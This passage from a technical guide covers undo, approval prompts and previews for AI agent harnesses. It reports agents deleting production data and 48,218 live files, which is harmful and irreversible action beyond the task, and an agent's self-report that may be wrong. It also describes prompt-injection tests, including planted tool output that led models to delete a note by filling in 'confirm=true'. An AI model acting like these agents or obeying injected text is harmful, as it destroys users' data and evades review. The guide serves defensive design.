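4. It waits for a cancellation or for the 48 hours to end.
5. If someone cancels, it clears the deletion time and restores the volume.
6. If nobody does, a second process disconnects the services that use the volume, destroys the data and tidies up the records.

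The wait has to survive server crashes and restarts, so Railway runs it on Temporal, which stores the history of each process and can resume it where it stopped. If an error occurs, the code clears the deletion time and reports the failure, which makes the error more likely to leave unwanted data in place than to delete something the user wanted to keep.

One branch of the published code, however, deletes the volume immediately if the request does not ask for a delay, or if the record of the user or of the set of changes is missing. Abdelwahab does not link this branch to the PocketOS case, but it is the kind of path to test, because an automated caller is more likely than a person at a dashboard to leave out a field. When information is missing, delaying or refusing the deletion is a safer default.

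A delayed deletion also protects only the layer where it operates. In May 2026 a Railway customer, docrocket-mad, asked for help in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* after a database command wiped a business's tables. The customer pointed to the PocketOS recovery. According to the accepted answer, the PocketOS agent had deleted a volume, but in this case the volume was intact and the database had carried out a valid command. Railway could not reverse individual commands, and the customer had no backups.

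Point-in-time recovery can reverse that kind of loss if someone has turned it on beforehand. It combines a full copy of the database with a log of later changes, so an operator can rebuild the data as they stood just before the bad command. Railway's *Changelog #0308* (2026) announced it as an early-access feature for MySQL databases.

### What checkpoints in coding agents restore

Several coding agents save checkpoints so that users can go back to an earlier state. In Claude Code, Anthropic creates one at every user prompt, and the user can rewind the files, the conversation or both. The name may suggest that a rewind restores everything the agent changed. In fact it covers much less:

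| Change since the checkpoint | Does a rewind undo it? |
|---|---|
| An edit made with the agent's file-editing tools | Yes |
| A new file made with those tools | Yes, by deleting it |
| A file deleted, moved or changed by a shell command | Generally not |
| An edit by a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts | Usually not |
| An edit by the user or by another session | Usually not |
| A change to a file that is a symbolic or hard link | No, Claude Code skips it |
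| A write to a database or an online service | No |

The exception for shell commands matters most because agents use them often. A rewind undoes a shell command's changes to a file only if the agent had also changed that file with an editing tool, because it restores the whole saved file. For the same reason, a rewind may remove the user's own edits to that file. Claude Code keeps snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after it last saved one. Anthropic tells users to keep using git for permanent history.

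Other products have similar gaps. CodeBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)* also excludes changes made by shell commands. In Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon Web Services, checkpoints last only for the current session and don't cover files outside the working directory. None of these checkpoint features would have helped PocketOS, whose agent used a shell command to delete data held by another company.

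Rewinding can also leave the agent with an inaccurate record of what has happened. In the version of this feature for developers who build their own agents, Anthropic restores the files but not the conversation, so the model still has a record of edits that no longer exist. It is more dangerous to rewind the conversation without undoing the agent's actions. Zhai and colleagues note that software can always roll back an agent's context by truncating it, but may not be able to reverse changes in the outside world. If a user rewinds the conversation to a point before the agent paid an invoice, the agent has no record of the payment and may pay again.

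*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes ACRFence, a system that logs irreversible effects. After a restoration, the agent must either reuse the logged result or continue on a separate branch. The log helps only if the software has recognised the effect as irreversible.

### GoEX and later recovery systems

*GoEX* was an early proposal to build undo into the software that runs an agent's actions. For a call to an online service, the program checked a table for a known reverse call. If the table had none, the program prompted the model to write one and recorded whether it worked. Patil and colleagues acknowledged that this gave no guarantee, and said they aimed to let the model be wrong "at most once" for each kind of call. Even one failure may be unacceptable if the call deletes customer records. A developer who needs more certainty can fill in the table beforehand and restrict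 the agent to the calls in it.

GoEX let users choose between two ways to undo a database change. The model could write a reverse command, which the program first tested on a small imitation of the database. Alternatively, the program could hold the transaction open until the user accepted the result. This guaranteed the rollback but was slower and could keep other users waiting. For actions that could not be undone, GoEX restricted the agent's access by supplying credentials only for the service named in the user's request. The paper described a design and did not measure how often the undo succeeded.

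Later systems focused more on tasks with several steps. *POLAR* traces many of them to the saga, a pattern that Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987 for long database operations. Each step has a compensating step, and if a later step fails, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order. In SagaLLM (2025), a model writes the compensating steps when it plans the task. STRATUS (2026) uses a separate undo agent, which records the actions taken and reverses them if a severity measure shows that they made matters worse.

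*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses tasks that change both local files and remote services. In its example, an agent cleans up a remote database and writes a local report of the changes. Restoring only the local files would remove the report but leave the database altered. Planarian takes snapshots of the local files and running programs, and sends requests to remote services through a proxy that records how to reverse them. For a database, the proxy saves the old values in the same transaction that overwrites them. In the researchers' own tests on system and database administration, tasks took 1% to 3% longer with Planarian.

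Recovery therefore need not add much overhead, but Planarian still depends on having a compensating action that succeeds, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes. Such systems are also still uncommon in research. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

### Where an undo stops working

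A backup cannot make people forget what they have read, so Waghmare and Sufi never class a disclosure as restorable, even when a saved copy exists. Patil and colleagues give deleting a Slack message as an example of an undo, but this works only if nobody has opened the message. For payments, *Task-State Governance* (2026) classes a completed settlement as irreversible. A refund is a new payment that may need the other party's cooperation.

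Other systems may also have acted on the change before anyone reverses it. While PocketOS was running on its three-month-old backup, its newer customers were missing from the database, but Stripe, its payment processor, was still billing them. Crane expected the cleanup to take weeks. If the developer controls the connected systems, those systems can be set to act only once a deletion is final. For example, the manager's mail service could send its farewell message at the end of the 60 days, when nobody can restore the account.

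A person pressing "undo" needs to know which effects, if any, will remain. *Task-State Governance* proposes a rollback screen that previews the steps it would restore and marks the effects it cannot offset automatically. Without those marks, a user may restore accounts and assume that messages have been withdrawn too.

Finally, somebody has to notice the error in time. In *Need to restore a deleted project with production data*, another Railway customer, gcerdas16, asked for a client's shop database back after the 48 hours had passed. A Railway employee replied that the company had permanently removed the project and kept no snapshots. A notice at the time of deletion makes such losses less likely. The harness or the service has to send it, because agents act more readily when an undo exists and often don't mention their doubts.

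The right length for the window depends on how someone would discover the mistake. PocketOS noticed almost at once because its whole service failed. A customer who pays but never logs in might notice only when the next monthly invoice fails to arrive, so 48 hours would be too short for the manager's database.

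## Choosing which writes must wait for approval

Some writes can't be undone whatever the developer does, and others can be undone only for a few days. A person should review at least some of these before they run. But every prompt takes time, and people who see many harmless prompts may stop reading them. The developer therefore has to decide which writes wait for approval, using facts the harness can check before each call.

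### What to consider about each write

The first consideration is whether anyone can undo the write. Cloudscape Design System's *User authorized actions* (2025), guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), calls for a simple authorisation when an assistant adds tags to a server, because the user can easily remove them, but an additional confirmation when it deletes a storage bucket. The software by Waghmare and Sufi requests approval by default for every write that the agent cannot undo exactly, even if a refund or a similar step could offset it.

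The number of items a write affects also matters. If the manager's agent deletes one account by mistake, she can probably sort it out with that customer over the phone, but if a bad filter deletes four thousand, she may not be able to work out which of them should have been kept.

Another consideration is whether the effect leaves the user's own environment, because backups can't recall a file or payment that has reached an outsider. Anthropic combined these considerations in a severity scale for grading what agents had done. Overwriting a scratch file in the local workspace scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

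Anthropic used a separate scale for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting production rows does the same damage whether or not anyone asked for it, but it is much more likely to be a mistake if nobody did. A requested action can still be a mistake. The manager asked for a deletion but not for the filter the agent chose, so the harness has to compare her request with the call's arguments as well as the function name.

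### Why the command alone is not enough

The same git push can be routine or leak code, depending on its destination. The command may not name that destination, because git can take it from the project's settings, so the harness has to look it up before deciding whether to ask for approval.

Waghmare and Sufi handle such differences by giving each tool the class of its worst effect and then writing rules that lower the class for particular arguments. A call that matches no rule keeps the worst class. They advise making each rule describe one narrow, safe form of the call, because a call can be harmful even if it contains no obviously dangerous word. For example, a database command that starts with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes data.

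Earlier calls in the session can also change a call's risk. The maintainers' blog for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, gives the example of an email search tool (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The tool becomes dangerous when the same agent also reads text from strangers and can send data out, because an attacker's text can then direct the agent to find private messages and send them to the attacker. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

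Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore has a session guard. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats every call that could send data out as irreversible, unless all the destinations are on an approved list. They replayed recorded benchmark runs to see when the guard would have required approval. It would have required approval for the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks where they could identify that action, whereas a rule that required approval for writes but not reads would have done so in 18. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have produced 1,904 prompts and the simpler rule 1,895.

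The 11 extra attacks count only if visiting a web page is treated as a possible leak, since a web address can carry data to whoever runs the site. The runs all came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The replay shows which actions would have waited for approval, but nobody answered the prompts, and a person might have approved them.

### Magentic-UI's ActionGuard

Magentic-UI, Microsoft's research prototype, sorts actions with a mixture of fixed labels and a model's judgement. Its ActionGuard works as follows:

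1. The developer labels each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is "always", clicking a button is "maybe" and scrolling is "never".
2. When the agent proposes an action labelled "never", the harness runs it at once.
3. When the label is "always", the harness asks the user to approve or refuse.
4. When the label is "maybe", the harness sends the proposed action and the history of the session to a language model that acts as a judge.
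5. If the judge answers "yes", the user has to approve the action. If it answers "no", the action runs.

The judge is prompted to require approval if an action could affect safety or security, be hard to undo, affect data, privacy or important system settings, or significantly affect other people. It is also prompted to require approval when unsure. Clicks that submit a form or make a purchase should therefore wait for approval, unlike clicks that only move the focus to another part of the page.

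The fixed labels make the clear cases fast and predictable, but an action that the developer wrongly labels "never" doesn't reach the judge. The history given to the judge may also include text from a malicious web page, which AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns could lead a model to rate a request as low-risk. It recommends that fixed rules make the final decision and that a model's rating be only an optional input. In Magentic-UI, for instance, a developer could require approval for every click on a payment page, regardless of the judge's output.

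Mozannar and colleagues tested the whole system on 24 adversarial scenarios, including requests to read private keys, fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions. None of the attacks succeeded with the default settings. When the researchers turned off the protections in a test version running on GPT-4o, hidden instructions got the agent to leak private keys and create a new access key for a GitHub account.

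The protections clearly helped, but the test cannot separate ActionGuard's contribution from that of the other protections. In some scenarios the agent ignored the hidden instructions on its own. In many, it proposed a new plan and waited for the user to accept it. When a user asked directly for a private key, the agent asked permission and then failed to find the file because it was running in an isolated container. Mozannar and colleagues do not report how often the judge alone decides correctly.

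They also watched 12 people use the system. Participants supported approvals for payments, emails and subscriptions, but six saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Two others preferred more approvals than strictly necessary. Three found it excessive to have to approve a changed plan after requesting the change themselves. A developer could remove some of these prompts by giving known harmless clicks, such as "add to cart", their own fixed label.

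### Labels from the tool's own developer

Microsoft's researchers could label their own system's actions, but many agents use tools that somebody else wrote. In MCP, a server offers the tools, and the host is the application that runs the model and forwards its calls. The server can attach four labels to each tool:

| Label | What it claims if true | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False |
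| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside systems or people | True |

A harness can use these labels to skip the prompt for a read-only tool or to show a warning before a destructive one. But whoever runs the server supplies the labels. Model Context Protocol notes that a server can label a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway, so the standard requires hosts to distrust labels unless they come from a trusted server.

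Even an accurate label describes the tool rather than the particular call, and none of the four labels can express how long a change can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi compared the labels of 481 tools with their own draft classes and found that 118 differed. A harness that followed the labels would have skipped approval for 20 tools that needed it under the draft classes, and asked for approval for 41 that didn't. Because the draft classes also contain errors, the comparison shows only that the choice of list affects which tools need approval.

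Many tools have no labels. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found none on 1,626 of 2,766 tools (58.8%). *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) covered 98,291 tools and found destructiveHint on 65.8% of them. Most of those tools were also labelled read-only, which makes destructiveHint meaningless. It was meaningful for only 12.9% of all tools, and 3.1% were labelled destructive.

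A server can also ask the user for confirmation through the host. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, examined the source code of servers and hosts and found that each side often relies on the other to ask for confirmation. One server for mapping software skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". But 32 of the 41 open-source hosts and development kits in the study had no approval step by default, and in 39 of the 41, labelling a tool as destructive made no difference. An estimated 90% of the servers' destructive tools had no confirmation either.

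Some servers require the call to include an argument such as "confirm=true". The model can fill in this argument itself, so it doesn't show that a person approved the call. Yao and colleagues planted an instruction in the titles that a note-keeping tool returned, telling the model to delete a second note. Even when that instruction did not mention the argument, the models supplied it and deleted the note in 127 of 169 attempts. They were low-cost models, but the weakness is in the design, because no person has to respond.

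Yao and colleagues then paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 open-source applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, the call would run without any enforced human approval. If every application required approval unless the tool's labels marked it as safe, that share would fall to 5.4%, all from destructive tools wrongly labeled as safe. But users would see many more prompts. Among tools that the researchers' software had wrongly flagged as destructive, the share of pairs that prompt the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

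Asking for approval by default is sensible when a server is unfamiliar. A developer can avoid most of the unnecessary prompts for tools an agent uses every day by checking what each tool does and recording its class in a separate list that the server cannot change.

### When a prompt is worth its cost

A simple comparison of expected costs can help decide whether to ask about a particular write. It needs these quantities:

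- *p* is the chance that the proposed action is wrong.
- *L* is the loss if a wrong action runs.
- *q* is the catch rate, the chance that the reviewer refuses a wrong action.
- *c* is the cost of one review, mainly the reviewer's time.
- *r* is the chance that the reviewer refuses a proper action.
- *V* is the cost of refusing a proper action, such as the delay.

If the harness does not ask, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it asks, the reviewer misses a share 1 − *q* of the wrong actions, so the expected loss from them falls to *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L*. But now every action costs *c* to review, and the reviewer wrongly refuses some of the proper ones, which adds (1 − *p*) × *r* × *V*. Asking is cheaper when

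*p* × *L* > *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L* + *c* + (1 − *p*) × *r* × *V*

and subtracting *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L* from both sides gives the rule:

**Ask when *q* × *p* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *r* × *V***

The left side is the average loss the review prevents, and the right side is what the review costs. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 0.5% of proposals are wrong, a review costs $0.50, and reviewers refuse 1% of correct ones at a cost of $5 each. The catch rate of 13.6% is the share of dangerous commands that paid testers refused in an Anthropic study.

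| Case | Loss prevented | Cost of asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong action costs $20,000 | $13.60 | $0.55 | Yes |
| A wrong action costs $100 | $0.07 | $0.55 | No |
| A wrong action costs $100, and 5% of proposals are wrong | $0.68 | $0.55 | Yes |

With the first set of numbers, asking is worthwhile when the loss exceeds about $810. The third case shows why the harness should look for signs of a mistake. If the call contains a date that came from neither the user nor a record, the action is more likely to be wrong, so even a modest loss can justify a prompt.

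A prompt can pass this test and still be a poor substitute for making the write reversible. In the first case, the expected loss without a prompt is $100 per action, and the weak review prevents only $13.60 of it, leaving $86.40. If the developer could instead add an undo that reduced the loss from a wrong action to $100, the expected loss would fall to $0.50 per action.

The rule treats each prompt separately, but each extra prompt may lower the catch rate for the next one. In Anthropic's study, the catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At 5%, the minimum loss that justifies a prompt rises to about $2,200. The developer can account for this effect by adding to *c* the expected loss from errors that later reviews miss because of the extra prompt. Suppose one unnecessary prompt lowers the catch rate by 0.1 percentage points on ten later reviews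 of $20,000 actions. The expected loss then rises by $0.10 on each, or $1 in total, which is more than the $0.55 the prompt itself costs.

Nobody will know these quantities precisely, but a developer can start with estimates from past incidents and try a range of values to see whether the answer changes. The rule also uses average loss, which is a doubtful measure when one mistake could ruin the company or when the loss falls on customers who never agreed to the risk. It is safer to require approval for those writes whatever the result of the calculation, and to look for a stronger check than one quick prompt.

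### How often to check an agent's progress

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied the related problem of how often a user should check an agent during a long task. They first watched eight people supervise real agents. When a result looked wrong, participants usually went back through the steps to find the first error, corrected it and had the agent redo the rest. Checking only at the end can therefore mean a long search and a lot of repeated work, but checking after every step wastes time when the steps are right.

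Their model chooses the checkpoints that minimise the expected total time. It needs the chance that each step is correct. If the user last checked the work at step *i*, the chance that the first error occurs at step *m* is

*p*(*i*+1) × … × *p*(*m*−1) × (1 − *p*(*m*))

where *p*(*k*) is the chance that the agent performs step *k* correctly. For each possible next checkpoint, the model adds the time for the check to the expected time for finding an error and redoing the work. It starts from the end of the task and works backwards to find the best checkpoint after each step.

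Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people from a university community, who supervised simulated agents in a shopping task, an image-editing task and a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the scheduled checks, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took when people checked only at the end. The scheduled checks were preferred by 81% of participants. They cut task time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened it by 4.5% when the error came late.

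These savings probably depend on how reliable the agent is. The simulated agents performed each step correctly 87.5% to 93% of the time, so they often failed somewhere in a task of 8 to 16 steps. With a more accurate agent, the model would schedule fewer checks. The study also did not compare the schedule to checking after every step.

The model and the asking rule both weigh the burden of a review against the harm of an error, but they suit different decisions. Zhou and colleagues count only time, and assume that the user recognises a wrong result at each checkpoint and that the agent can then redo the work. Those assumptions are reasonable for a spreadsheet but fail for an email to the wrong person, because the check comes after the email has gone. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that future work explore mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, regardless of the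 agent's expected accuracy. A developer could use the model's checkpoint schedule for the reversible parts of a task and the asking rule for each irreversible write.

The participants also wanted fewer checks on tasks that seemed easy, such as filling a shopping cart, although agents often failed at that task. Users who set their own approval rules may make the same misjudgement.

### How permission rules widen

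A permission rule determines whether the harness allows, refuses or asks the user about a whole class of calls. Users often create one in the middle of a task by choosing "don't ask again" in a prompt. They judge only the harmless call in front of them, but the rule also covers later calls that may do much more damage.

For example, an agent may ask to run a short Python program that counts the rows in a table. If the user allows every command that starts with "python", the agent can also run a Python program that deletes the table. The rule allows almost anything, because Python can run whatever code the agent writes.

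According to Anthropic's June 2026 figures, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had manually created a rule that allowed some shell commands. 5% allowed any shell command outright, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. It is unclear whether these last two figures are shares of all active users or only of those who had created a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who created a rule created a very broad one. Otherwise, about half did.

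Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used bypass mode, which turns the prompts off. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Some of those sessions may have run in isolated environments where the agent could do little harm, so the figures don't measure how often removing the prompts was dangerous. Still, developers cannot assume that a prompt they add will keep appearing.

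AWS recommends limiting each standing permission to a specific command, form of argument or resource, and never approving all future operations of a type. Users should be able to review and revoke the permissions they have given. High-risk operations should either never receive standing permission or need to be confirmed again at set intervals. For example, the manager could let the agent soft-delete up to 20 accounts at a time in the test database, while every deletion in the production database still needs her approval.

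The harness can also ignore a rule that is too broad. When its automated reviewer is on, Claude Code suspends rules that would allow arbitrary code to run, because those commands would otherwise skip the review. The rules stay in the user's settings and apply again when the user switches to another mode.

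## Producing a preview: diffs, dry runs and saved plans

When the harness holds a write for approval, it must show the reviewer what the write would do. For a file edit, it can compare the old text with the new. For a database change, it can make the change provisionally, read the result and undo it. Some infrastructure tools calculate their own previews. For a message, the best preview is the complete message. Each method leaves out some effects, and whoever builds the review step needs to know which ones.

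### File edits

To preview an edit to a text file, the harness applies the edit to a copy in memory and compares the copy with the file on disk. A diff program looks for the longest series of lines that both versions contain in the same order. It marks lines found only in the old version with a minus sign and lines found only in the new one with a plus sign, so a changed line appears twice. It usually shows a few unchanged lines around each change for context.

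Suppose an agent edits the setting that controls how long the manager's database keeps deleted accounts:

```
 deleted_accounts:
-  keep_for_days: 60
+  keep_for_days: 6
```

This diff shows the complete edit, but it doesn't show that tonight's cleanup job will permanently erase every account the company deleted between 6 and 60 days ago. To preview that effect, the harness would have to run the cleanup job's query with the new setting and count the accounts it selects.

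A diff can also be an incomplete record of edits. By default, "git diff" leaves out new files that git isn't tracking yet, and for images and other binary files it reports only that the contents differ. A shell command gives the harness no new text to compare, so the harness would have to run the command on a copy of the folder and compare the copy before and after.

### A cleanup script that deleted 55,550 files

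The difference between code and its effect matters most when an agent writes a script and then runs it. In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* and other news reports are based on that post, which is no longer on Reddit. Antipov (2026) notes in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that nobody has independently confirmed the loss.

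According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had asked for eleven repairs to software for analysing historical stock-options data, and had told the agent to leave the working files alone. The last repair involved rebuilding a "mirror", a copy of the project used for testing. The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror. That mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to another location on the disk, in this case the live project. The script left the junctions in place but followed them and deleted the live project's files.

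The script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and were meant to be deleted. The other 48,218 came from the live project and included its git history, and the developer had no current copy in a remote repository.

A reviewer could easily have approved this script, because a diff would have shown code for deleting an old test copy, with a sensible-looking safeguard. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* reports that the Python script was supposed to avoid following symbolic links, which can make one folder lead to another. A Windows junction also does this but is not a symbolic link, so the safeguard didn't work.

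A dry run would have gone through the same folders and, instead of deleting each file, recorded its real location after following any links. Reconstructed from the reported figures, the result would have been roughly this:

| Real location | Files to delete |
|---|---|
| Old mirror | 7,332 |
| Live project, including its git history | 48,218 |
| Total | 55,550 |

Anyone who knows that only the mirror should be removed can see the mistake in the second row. A plain list of paths might not have shown it, because a file reached through a junction can have a path that begins with the mirror's name. The total would also have been a warning, since the mirror had less than a seventh as many files of its own.

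The dry run has to choose files with the same code as the real run. If the agent had made the list with a separate command that recognised junctions, the list would have contained 7,332 files and looked safe. The dry run should also remove duplicates from its list. If two junctions lead to the same file, a real deletion finds it once, but a dry run finds it twice because it leaves the file in place.

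A short command can have an effect that its text doesn't show. Docker's *coding agent horror stories the rm rf incident* describes a case from November 2025 in which Claude Code had created a folder named "~" by mistake and tried to remove it with "rm -rf ~". The shell, the program that interprets commands, replaces an unquoted "~" with the path of the user's home directory, so the command deleted the home directory instead. A preview would have revealed this only if it showed the path that the shell substituted.

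The dry run must also cover everything that will run. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes an agent that tested whether a script would refuse to delete the home directory. The script correctly identified the directory as dangerous to delete, but the test's cleanup step used the same variable name and deleted it. A dry run of the script alone would have missed this because the delete command was in the test.

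Futurism described another case, in which an agent deleted a folder of family photos while organising a desktop. The agent later wrote that its script had targeted what it thought was an empty folder. That explanation may be wrong, but a file count before the deletion would have shown that the folder wasn't empty.

### Database changes

Many databases can make a group of changes provisionally in a transaction, and then either commit them or roll them back. The harness can use this to preview a write:

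1. It opens a transaction and counts the rows in the affected table and in any linked tables.
2. It runs the agent's exact statement.
3. It counts the rows again and saves a sample of those that the statement removed or altered.
4. It rolls the transaction back, which restores the data.

The counts in the linked tables are needed because a database usually reports only how many rows it deleted from the table named in the statement. If it also deletes each account's invoices, the reported number may still include only the accounts.

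A simpler preview replaces the deletion with a search that uses the same filter. This lists the accounts without changing anything, but doesn't show the effects of triggers or any linked deletions. Running the real statement shows these too but, as in GoEX, may keep other users waiting.

A rollback doesn't undo everything. The counter that generates record numbers may keep its new value, which is usually harmless. In MySQL, DROP TABLE and many other commands that change a database's structure commit automatically, so previewing one would carry it out. A trigger could also contact an outside service during the preview. The harness should run only statements it can roll back, and use an isolated copy to preview the others.

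Some databases also delay certain checks until the commit, so a statement can succeed in the preview and fail when the change is committed. The preview still won't include the farewell messages, which another system sends.

### The manager's 42 accounts

The following example is invented. The manager asks the agent to delete the inactive customer accounts. She has 42 in mind, all customers who stopped using the product more than a year ago. The agent proposes this query:

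```
DELETE FROM accounts
WHERE NOT EXISTS (
  SELECT 1 FROM logins
  WHERE logins.account_id = accounts.id
    AND logins.logged_in_at >= '2025-10-01'
);
```

It matches 1,312 accounts. The extra 1,270 belong to customers who use the product only through its API, which lets their own software connect to it. That software identifies itself with a key and never logs in, so the table of logins has no entry for these customers.

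The agent's summary is "Delete inactive accounts". This repeats the manager's request, so she has no reason to object.

The query deletes every account without a login since 1 October 2025. A programmer who knows that some API customers never log in might spot the problem. To anyone else the query would look correct, because nothing in it indicates that such customers exist.

The preview divides the accounts by how they matched the filter:

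| | Last login before 1 October 2025 | No login on record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 42 | 1,270 | 1,312 |
| Sample account | Harrow Prints, last login March 2025 | Delta Freight, last API request today | |
| Accounts that used the API in the last 30 days | 0 | 1,241 | 1,241 |
| Active subscriptions | 0 | 1,198 | 1,198 |
| Invoices that the database would also delete | 388 | 14,606 | 14,994 |

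Only the preview shows the error. The total of 1,312 is about 31 times what the manager expects, and Delta Freight used the product today. If she had no number in mind, the total might not worry her, but the 1,198 active subscriptions should.

The harness can produce these groups without knowing anything about API customers. It can divide records by how they matched the filter and always give missing values their own group, because a missing date often means something different from an old one. The developer can list in advance which linked records matter, such as subscriptions and unpaid invoices. The harness should draw the sample itself, since an agent that has misunderstood "inactive" may choose examples that fit its misunderstanding.

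Suppose the manager now tells the agent to keep any account that has used the API in the last 30 days. The harness has to preview the new query too, and it matches 71 accounts. The additional 29 are API customers with no recent requests. Some of them may have left, but others may pay for a report that their software fetches once a quarter, so she still has to decide whether to keep them.

### Terraform plans

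HashiCorp's Terraform manages servers, databases and networks from text files that describe what should exist. After an agent edits those files, Terraform reads the current state of the objects it already manages, compares it with the new description, and proposes what to create, alter or destroy to make the two match, according to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*.

A plan can show a destructive effect that a diff of the text files would not. In HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, the user changes a secret value attached to an existing object. This is a small edit in the file, but Terraform can't update the value in place, so the plan marks the object "must be replaced", which means destroying it and creating a new one. The plan's summary line is "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy". Replacing the object in the tutorial does no damage because it is only a randomly generated name,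 but replacing a database could destroy all the data in it.

A Terraform plan leaves out several things. Terraform marks a value that it can't determine beforehand, such as a new server's identifier, as "known after apply". It hides secret values, so a reviewer can see that a password will change but not what it will become. The plan also doesn't cover objects that Terraform doesn't manage, or show how removing a server will affect a program that depends on it.

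The reviewer also needs to know which options the agent used. With "-refresh=false", Terraform skips the check for outside changes. This speeds up planning, but HashiCorp warns that it can make the plan incomplete or incorrect. With "-target", Terraform plans only for the selected objects and whatever they depend on. In either case, "0 to destroy" is weaker evidence than in a full plan.

By default, Terraform's plan command produces a speculative plan, which describes the changes but can't be applied. The "-out" option saves the plan to a file, and Terraform makes only the changes listed in that file when applying it. Terraform doesn't prompt for confirmation before applying a saved plan, so the harness has to obtain approval first. The file contains secrets in plain text, including those Terraform hides in its terminal output, so the harness should keep it away from the model and out of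 the repository.

A harness can convert a saved plan into JSON, a format that programs can read, and search every object's list of actions for "delete". This also finds replacements, because HashiCorp's format lists each one as a deletion and a creation. In a plan with hundreds of changes, this search is more reliable than a person looking for the word "replaced".

### Kubernetes dry runs

Kubernetes is a system for running software on a cluster of machines. Its command-line tool, kubectl, offers a dry run in two modes. In client mode, kubectl only prints the object it would send. In server mode, it sends the request to the cluster, which processes it almost as usual but doesn't store the result. Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains that the server fills in default values, checks the object and applies the cluster's own modifications before returning the final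 version. The "kubectl diff" command shows how this version differs from the current object.

Server mode gives the better preview because the cluster may change the agent's request. For example, a company may run a webhook, an extra program that the server calls for each request, to add a memory limit to all new software. Client mode would not show that limit.

A webhook can have effects of its own, such as writing to another system. Under the design in Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018), the server therefore rejects a dry run if an applicable webhook has not declared that it supports dry runs. A preview that silently skipped the webhook could mislead the reviewer. The design also leaves some generated values empty, such as an object's unique identifier, because the real request would produce different ones.

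After the server stores a change, background programs called controllers carry out most of the work. In the documentation for Knative, which runs on Kubernetes, *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run* notes that during a dry run controllers don't act on the request, no programs start and nothing contacts outside systems. A new version of a service can therefore pass the dry run and crash as soon as it starts.

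Deletions are more dangerous for the same reason. If an agent deletes a namespace (a named group of objects), a controller then deletes everything inside it. The dry run confirms only that the server would accept the deletion of the namespace, so the harness has to list the contents separately.

Changes to several objects cause another problem, because Kubernetes has no transaction that covers them and kubectl sends a separate request for each. If an agent is creating a namespace and a service in it, the dry run of the service can fail because the namespace doesn't exist yet. In the real run, a request may fail after earlier ones have succeeded, which leaves the cluster in a state that no preview showed.

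### Messages

A new message has no earlier version to compare it with, so the preview should be the message exactly as the harness will send it, after it has filled in any template. It should include:

- the sending account and every recipient's full address, including blind copies, with the members of group addresses where the harness can find them
- the full text, including any earlier messages quoted below a reply
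- every attachment, in a form that the reviewer can open

Cloudscape Design System recommends identifying affected resources by their unique identifiers. For an email, that means the recipient's address, since an address book can contain two people called Anna Schmidt. The preview also needs to include the quoted text, because a short reply to a customer may have an internal discussion of her account underneath it. A reviewer who saw only an agent's summary, such as "Reply to Anna with the price list", would miss both problems.

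A preview that shows the complete message can still omit some effects of sending it. An outside mailing list may not disclose its members, and a recipient's software may forward the message automatically. If the message links to a shared document, the preview should state who can open the document, because the link doesn't show this.

### When no faithful preview exists

Some effects can't be calculated beforehand. A payment company may offer a test mode, but a successful test with an invented card doesn't show whether the company will accept a real customer's card. A database trigger may call a service that has no dry run. The system's state can also change between the preview and the execution.

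Randomness is easier to deal with. If a script selects 100 customers at random for a price increase, a dry run will list different customers from the real run. The harness can select the customers first, save the list and ask the reviewer to approve it. The same works for text that a model writes for each customer, as long as the harness saves the text and sends it unchanged.

To preview the remaining effects, the developer can actually run the write on a copy of the environment and compare the copy before and after. This shows what scripts and triggers do, but the copy must be fully separate from the original. If the developer in the September case had copied the old mirror with its junctions intact, testing the cleanup script on the copy could have deleted the same live files. A test environment can also contain credentials that work elsewhere, as PocketOS discovered. Claude Code has a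 sandbox that limits which files a command can reach, although Antipov notes that on Windows it requires WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows.

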